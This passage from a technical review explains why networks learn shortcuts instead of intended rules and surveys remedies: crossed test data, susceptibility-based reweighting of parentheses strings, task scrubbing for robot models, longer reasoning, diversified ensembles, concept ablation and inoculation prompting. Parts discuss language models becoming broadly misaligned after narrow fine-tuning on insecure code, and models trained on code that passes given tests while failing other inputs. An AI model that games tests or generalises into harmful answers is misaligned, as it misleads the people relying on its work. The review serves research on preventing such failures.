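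The finding that a model became broadly misaligned doesn't show which of these happened. Other work that Yang and Park cite suggests one reason a broad change might be easy to learn. In several cases where models generalised far beyond their fine-tuning data, much of the effect amounted to adding a single direction to the model's activations, towards a concept the pretrained model already had. If harmful behaviour is such a concept, one adjustment could produce both insecure code and harmful answers, while the narrow rule would also need a condition limiting that adjustment to code.

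## What can break the tie

When a shortcut and the intended rule reach the same training loss, something else has to make a network learn the intended one. Designers can add examples on which the two rules differ, choose a network that learns the intended rule more easily, train several models and pick one, or identify the unwanted rule and steer training away from it. Each of these methods adds an assumption or information that the loss does not contain. Changing the proportions of the ordinary training examples and letting the model reason for longer during training seem at first to need neither.

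### Examples that separate the rules

Adding training examples that the shortcut gets wrong breaks the tie, though trained networks may need far more of them than an ideal learner would. Knowing which examples to collect is harder, because designers have to suspect a shortcut before they can look for cases where it fails.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, studied a shortcut that they knew about in advance. They worked with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In a simulator, they trained the models on two tasks that involve picking up a bowl, with a different camera angle for each task. The intended rule is to do what the instruction asks. A model that recognises the camera angle and ignores the instruction fits the training data equally well. To separate the two rules, the researchers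 crossed the tasks with the angles:

| | Camera angle A | Camera angle B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction for task A | training | crossed test |
| Instruction for task B | crossed test | training |

They measured how often a model completed the instructed task in the crossed episodes, and how often it attempted the task that matched the camera angle, which they called the shortcut rate. One model, π0, completed 70% of its attempts in the training combinations and none in the crossed ones, where its shortcut rate was 99%. A smaller model, SmolVLA, completed 10% of the crossed episodes but never went for the wrong bowl, so its failures had another cause.

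Training on the crossed combinations would have broken the tie. Gerigk and colleagues left them out because varied robot demonstrations are expensive to collect and they wanted a remedy that didn't need such data.

In ordinary robot data, the viewpoint, background, object colours and starting position of the arm may all differ between tasks without anyone intending it, and any of them could become a shortcut. Designers can guard against cues they haven't listed by recording both tasks in the same place and alternating between them, much as a medical trial assigns patients to treatments at random. But this works only for cues that the recording procedure can separate from the task, and some cases that would distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule are too rare or too dangerous to record.

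### A different mixture of the same kind of data

Wang and Murfet changed how often the parentheses networks saw certain strings, without adding any string on which the nesting and counting rules disagree. Their method relies on the odds formula, which favours the solution with the lower λ when the losses are equal. Changing the mixture of strings can change λ by different amounts for different solutions.

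To decide which strings to add, they used a quantity called a susceptibility. It measures how quickly the average of some quantity φ changes when one training string x gets slightly more weight. The average is over weight settings w near a trained network, drawn in the same way as for estimating λ. The formula is

χ_x = −Cov[ φ(w), ℓ_x(w) − L(w) ],

where ℓ_x is the loss on the string x, L is the average loss on all strings and Cov is the covariance. Giving x more weight makes settings with a high loss on x less likely. If φ is also high at those settings, its average falls, which explains the minus sign. Wang and Murfet took φ to be the excess loss L(w) − L(w\*), because the usual estimate of λ is proportional to its average. They therefore expected a string with a positive susceptibility to raise λ.

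Each string has two susceptibilities, χ^N at the nesting solution and χ^E at the counting solution (E for equal count). Suppose we want to lower λ by a small amount ε at the nesting solution and raise it by ε at the counting solution. The smallest change in the weights of the strings that does this is

dh = ε [ (a + b) χ^E − (b + c) χ^N ] / (ac − b²),

where a is the sum of (χ^N)² over all strings, c is the sum of (χ^E)² and b is the sum of χ^N χ^E. When b is zero and a equals c, this reduces to

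dh = (ε/a)(χ^E − χ^N).

A string with χ^N = 3 and χ^E = 1 then loses weight, and one with the values reversed gains the same amount.

Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings in 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained. They averaged them over the three networks with the highest nesting scores and over the three with the lowest. The strings with the largest gaps between the two averages included two recognisable types:

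- An "almost nested" string is a properly nested string followed by two extra closing parentheses, such as `(())))`. These strings had high susceptibilities in the nesting networks.
- An "almost equal" string has two more parentheses of one type than of the other, and its running count spends at least as many steps below zero as above it. An example is `)))(`. These strings had high susceptibilities in the counting networks.

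The pattern makes some intuitive sense. In `(())))` the running count drops below zero only at the last two symbols, so a network that checks for a count below zero has little to detect. In `)))(` the count is below zero throughout, but the totals differ by only two, so a network that compares totals has only a small difference to detect.

Wang and Murfet then made two new training mixtures, each time replacing part of the False half of the data with newly generated strings of one type. In the first, almost nested strings made up more than a third of the False examples, compared with about 0.5% of randomly generated strings. In the second, almost equal strings rose from about 4% to about 70% of the False examples. The reported counts for the second mixture don't quite balance, since they removed 67,100 strings and added 76,000 (four copies of 19,000). They trained 100 networks on each mixture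 and 100 on the original data, using ten sets of starting weights and ten orders of the examples.

| Training data | Mean nesting score | λ of nesting networks on these data | λ of counting networks on these data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | baseline | baseline |
| More almost nested strings | 0.004 | much higher | about the same |
| More almost equal strings | 0.497 | much lower | somewhat lower |

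The λ columns describe 15 existing three-layer networks, for which Wang and Murfet re-estimated λ on each mixture. The almost nested strings had the predicted effect, and all 100 networks trained with them learned to count. The almost equal strings moved the networks towards nesting, but not for the expected reason. They were chosen to raise λ for the counting networks, and λ fell for both types instead.

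Wang and Murfet suggest that the formula may have failed because it assumes tiny changes in the data, and these were large. Another possible reason is that the susceptibility follows the average excess loss on the original data, whereas λ on the new mixture depends on the loss on the new data. Suppose a network has a single weight w and loss w². If a new mixture makes the loss 10% steeper, the weight stays closer to zero and the average of the old excess loss falls by about 9%, but λ is still 1/2. A susceptibility can therefore indicate a change in λ that doesn't happen, even when the change in the data is small.

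The retraining results are consistent with the likelihood argument, because both rules give the same label to every added string and so still fit the data equally well. The added strings only change how many slightly wrong versions of each rule remain plausible. The same method can push networks towards either rule, though it worked better towards the shortcut.

Wang and Murfet used information about the intended rule before the reweighting, when they sorted the existing networks by nesting score. They computed that score from distinguishing examples such as `())(`. The remedy needs such examples, or another way of recognising a nesting network, to identify which susceptibilities belong to which rule and so choose the direction of the reweighting. The examples don't need to be in the training data.

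A mean score of 0.497 is also far from a guarantee of nesting. The experiment had no comparison group trained on strings picked by a simpler criterion, such as how often existing networks get them nearly wrong. It therefore gives good evidence that the mixture can influence how a tie is broken, but weaker evidence that susceptibilities are the best way to choose it.

In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet reweighted the training text of a language model with three million parameters to control its induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues a phrase by copying what followed it earlier in the text. Removing the relevant words from the training loss almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, and giving them two or four times the usual weight made it form sooner. This experiment had no competing rules with equal loss, and the reweighted models did somewhat worse on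 the original text. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model, although Wang and Murfet expect the ratio to be lower for larger models.

### Assumptions built into the network and its training

Designers can also keep the same data and change the model. The LSTMs in the parentheses study never learned to count, although they had the same data as the transformers. The robot experiments found similar differences between much larger models. Before any remedy, the shortcut rate at the largest difference in camera angle was 0% for SmolVLA and between 99% and 100% for π0, π0.5 and MiniVLA.

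Gerigk and colleagues also replaced the pretrained vision-language model inside SmolVLA and kept the rest of the design. With an earlier version of the same component, the shortcut rate rose to 45%. With Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best average score on general benchmarks among the components they tried, the robot rarely succeeded and often followed the camera angle. General ability therefore didn't predict resistance to the shortcut. Resistance to one cue also didn't reliably carry over to another. A copy of SmolVLA without its earlier training on robot actions had a shortcut rate of 17% for the camera angle and 100% for a background colour in another simulator. An engineer choosing an architecture for its resistance to a shortcut still needs a crossed test of that shortcut.

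Penalties added to the training loss have the same limitation. Weight decay moved one-layer networks towards the counting rule but two-layer networks towards the nesting rule, so it helps only a designer who already knows which rule it favours in a given network.

Gerigk and colleagues designed a penalty for their particular shortcut, which they call task scrubbing. They attach a small classifier to the model's image features and train it to name the task. The training signal from this classifier reaches the image-processing layers with its sign reversed, so those layers change in ways that make the classifier fail. The total loss is

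L = L_action + w · L_task,

where L_action is the usual loss on the robot's movements, L_task is the classifier's loss and w sets the strength of the penalty. The image features keep shifting, so the instruction becomes the steadier guide to which task the robot should do. The features still contain the task at the end, and a new classifier trained afterwards could recover it from them.

Scrubbing reduced π0's shortcut rate from 99% to 0% and raised its success in the crossed cases from 0% to 48%, with no meaningful drop in success on the training combinations. For π0.5, one of three training runs kept a shortcut rate of about 90%, and average success on the training combinations fell from 66% to 45%. On a physical robot, a version of SmolVLA was instructed to put a cup on the left or the right, and in training the cup's colour and a towel in the background both indicated the side. In every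 crossed trial, it followed these cues before scrubbing and the instruction afterwards. This test used one training run per condition and 20 trials per combination.

A simpler penalty on how much the model attends to the images worked for the SmolVLA versions, but π0 still had a shortcut rate of 68%.

Scrubbing assumes that the images shouldn't determine which task the robot does, and it needs a task label for every demonstration. It also uses the crossed cases, because Gerigk and colleagues chose w for each model partly by the model's success on them. They say setting w reliably from ordinary data is still an open problem.

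Training with longer reasoning seems to require no such knowledge. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with a loss that depends only on the final answer and varied how many steps the models could take to reach it. Some were looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, and others were language models that write out their reasoning up to a length limit. Accuracy on ordinary test problems stopped improving after a modest number of steps, but accuracy on problems unlike those in training kept rising. Xue and colleagues recommend training with longer reasoning than ordinary validation scores would suggest.

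One of their explanations is that repeating one step many times can only produce functions with a particular structure. Their example uses a ring of numbers. In a small version, the numbers are 0 to 4 and the intended rule is "go to the next number, and from 4 back to 0". The training data include the answers for 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the model has to supply the answer for 4. If the model can represent any function, all five possible answers fit the data.

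Now suppose the model has to reach its answers by applying one function six times:

- The intended rule is still possible, because six steps around a ring of five end one place further on.
- Sending 4 to 1 creates a loop of four numbers (1, 2, 3, 4). No function produces this loop when applied six times, because six steps around a loop of four are the same as two steps, which only swap pairs.
- Sending 4 to 2, 3 or 4 leaves the number 1 outside any loop, although it is the answer for 0. After six steps on five numbers, every path has entered a loop, so 1 could not be an answer.

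Only the intended rule is left. With five steps, the intended rule is impossible because five steps around a ring of five lead back to the start, and sending 4 to 1 is the only answer that fits. With seven steps, both are possible. Xue and colleagues prove that for suitable larger rings, nearly every sufficiently large number of steps leaves only the intended rule. For a ring of 2,311 numbers, the share is at least 75%.

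The number of steps therefore works as an assumption about the rule. Six steps favour "4 goes to 0" because that rule forms a single ring, and designers who intended "4 goes to 1" would get the wrong answer every time. Real problems may well suit repeated steps, so longer reasoning would be a good assumption for them. But in the experiments with written reasoning, the "different problems" were mathematics problems on other topics, so the gains may come from broader skill rather than from losing a shortcut.

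### Several models, then a choice

Instead of relying on one training run to find the right rule, engineers can train several models to follow different rules and choose among them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own predictions. Their example is a set of photographs in which cows always stand on grass and camels always stand on sand. The method also needs photographs without labels from the place where engineers will use the model, and some of these have to show unusual pairings. The training objective is

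Σ_i L(f_i) + c₁ Σ_(i≠j) MI(f_i, f_j) + c₂ Σ_i R(f_i).

The first term is the ordinary loss of each head f_i on the labelled photographs. MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled photographs, which measures how much knowing one prediction helps in guessing the other. The last term stops a head from giving every unlabelled photograph the same label. The weights c₁ and c₂ are adjustable.

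If the unlabelled photographs show every pairing of animal and background equally often, a head that recognises the animal and one that recognises the background have zero mutual information. Two heads that both follow the background always agree, so their mutual information is log 2, about 0.69. Lee and colleagues don't simply reward disagreement, because a head could then rely on the same feature as another head and reverse its answers on the unlabelled photographs.

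After training, the photographs on which the heads disagree most are good candidates for distinguishing examples. An engineer has a few of them labelled and keeps the head that gets the most right. Designers therefore don't have to think of distinguishing examples themselves, as long as the unlabelled photographs contain some.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the models one after another. The first gets ordinary training. The second minimises its loss on the labelled data plus a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled data. For two classes, the penalty for each unlabelled example is

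−α log[ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ],

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give each class and α sets the strength.

They prove that in a simple case this makes the second model use the other feature. Suppose colour and shape each take the value 0 or 1 and always match the label in training, and the first model follows colour. In the unlabelled examples, colour and shape differ. When colour is 1 and shape is 0, the first model answers 1, so the penalty is lowest if the second answers 0. When colour is 0 and shape is 1, the penalty is lowest if the second answers 1. In both cases the second model's answer equals the shape.

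In one of their experiments, each handwritten digit from 0 to 9 had its own colour in training, but colours were random in testing. Ordinary training reached 12.3% accuracy, about what guessing would give, while the better of their two models reached 90.2%. On photographs of household and office objects in different visual styles, their method reached 51.1% and ordinary training 50.4%.

Teney and colleagues look for different rules by comparing the models' gradients, which show how each model's output responds to small changes in the input. They penalise each pair of models by the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients, which is zero when the gradients are at right angles. Models could satisfy this penalty trivially by relying on different isolated pixels, so a second penalty keeps the gradients close to the kinds of variation in real images, which the method learns from unlabelled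 examples.

They tested it on collages of four small images, all of which matched the label in training. In each of four tests, only one image still predicted the label. A model trained the ordinary way relied on the handwritten digit and averaged 62.5% over the four tests, where guessing gives 50%. When they trained eight models with the new method, the best model for each test averaged 76.2%. Fine-tuning and combining the models raised this to 85.4%, close to the 85.5% from training directly on data like the test data. Two models would not have been enough, because there were four cues.

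A method that produces a model with the intended rule still has to identify that model. All the models do well on the training data, so their ordinary scores can't show which one to choose. Lee and colleagues choose using labels that act as distinguishing examples. With four labels, their method did better than two other approaches that used 128. In another experiment, where each image joined a digit to a vehicle, one label was enough. They point out that a person who knows that the vehicle is what matters could also have chosen without any new label, by looking at which part of the image each head used. Teney and colleagues report the accuracy of the best model, assuming a perfect choice. On their pathology images, different models did best at the two unseen hospitals, but they found that fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the target hospital would have been enough to rank the models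 almost perfectly.

These methods can also fail because of the choice of unlabelled data. If 90% of the unlabelled animals stand on their usual background, the animal head and the background head have a mutual information of about 0.37, so the objective pushes the heads away from the two rules the engineers hoped to find. Pagliardini and colleagues note that if the second model can easily tell labelled examples from unlabelled ones, it can follow the first model's shortcut on the labelled data and give the opposite answers to the first model on the unlabelled data.

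Benoit and co-workers later studied the methods of Lee and Pagliardini and their colleagues together, and found that performance depends strongly on the mixture of the unlabelled data. Using the second-best architecture and pretraining could lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. The best architecture also depended on the unlabelled data, and training more models did not solve these problems in practice. An engineer therefore needs outside information to choose the unlabelled data and the network, as well as the final model.

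An ordinary ensemble, which averages the predictions of models trained with different seeds, doesn't have the same effect. Lee and colleagues tested both on bird photographs, with the training data changed so that land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. They measured accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background.

| Method (two models each) | Accuracy on the hardest combination |
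|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, choosing one model with labels | 36.0% |
| Diversified heads, choosing one with labels | 82.4% |

The labels hardly helped the ordinary ensemble, because neither of its models had learned to rely on the bird. Averaging reduces errors that differ between models, but it can't remove errors they all share. If different seeds lead to different rules, as in some of the parentheses networks, the average follows whichever rule is more common or produces more confident predictions, which may not be the intended one.

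A deliberately diverse ensemble can be useful even if nobody chooses among its members, because their disagreement shows where the training data don't determine the answer. Pagliardini and colleagues trained four-model ensembles on half the classes of an image collection and tested them on images from unfamiliar classes. Ordinary ensembles often gave their answer a probability above 0.9, whereas most of the diverse ensemble's probabilities were below 0.7. On familiar classes, the ordinary ensemble was 92% accurate and the diverse one 91.2%. A system could pass the uncertain cases to a person, who would label distinguishing examples one at a time.

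### Steering fine-tuning

Diversity methods need unlabelled examples on which the rules disagree. These are hard to choose for a language model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, because the model might misbehave in almost any conversation. Yang and Park steered a model by copying the activations of another that generalised well, but this works only if someone has already tested the other model. Two methods published in 2025 instead specify the unwanted behaviour, either as a representation inside the network or in words.

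Casademunt and co-workers call their method concept ablation fine-tuning. It uses the finding that a language model represents many concepts as directions in its activations. Interpretability tools find candidate directions, and a person or another model judges which ones represent a concept that should not influence what the model learns. During fine-tuning, the method removes the activations' component along each of these directions. If v is a direction of length 1 and h is the vector of activations, the network continues with

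h′ = h − (h · v) v.

The fine-tuning examples stay the same. A rule that depends on the removed concept can't lower the loss, so training has to fit the examples some other way.

The researchers tried the method on three tasks. On one, fine-tuning that leads to broad misalignment, it made misaligned answers about ten times less frequent without reducing performance on the training task. In the insecure-code example, removing a direction for harmful intent would leave a narrow change in coding habits as the easier way to fit the data. The added information is the judgement that a certain direction is irrelevant to the task. The method can fail if the tools don't find the direction, if the network spreads the concept over many directions, or if the intended rule also needs the concept.

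In inoculation prompting, developers fine-tune a model with a short instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. Tan and co-workers fine-tuned a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction saying that the model always speaks Spanish. Without the instruction, the model wrote in capitals but still answered in English. The same method reduced broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning. Wichers and co-workers, who developed the technique independently, tested it in four settings. In one, they trained a model on code that passed the given tests but failed on other inputs, with prompts that asked for such code. Across the settings, the models picked up less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the ability that the training was meant to teach.

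The reason seems to be that the model learns little from behaviour it already predicts. Suppose that without the instruction the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1%. The loss is then about 4.6, and training strongly raises the probability of Spanish. If the instruction raises that probability to 95%, the loss starts at about 0.05, and there is little left to learn about Spanish. The capitals are still improbable, so the model learns those. Tan and co-workers propose a similar explanation, and Wichers and co-workers found that prompts which drew out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before fine-tuning also worked better as inoculation.

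The changed training data still fit two rules equally well, "always answer in Spanish" and "answer in Spanish when told to", because every example now includes the instruction. The pretrained model already follows the second rule, so fine-tuning gives it little push toward the first. Inoculation therefore relies on what the model learned in pretraining. It also relies on a designer to name the unwanted trait, so it doesn't protect against traits that nobody noticed in the data. The model may still show an inoculated trait when a user asks for it.
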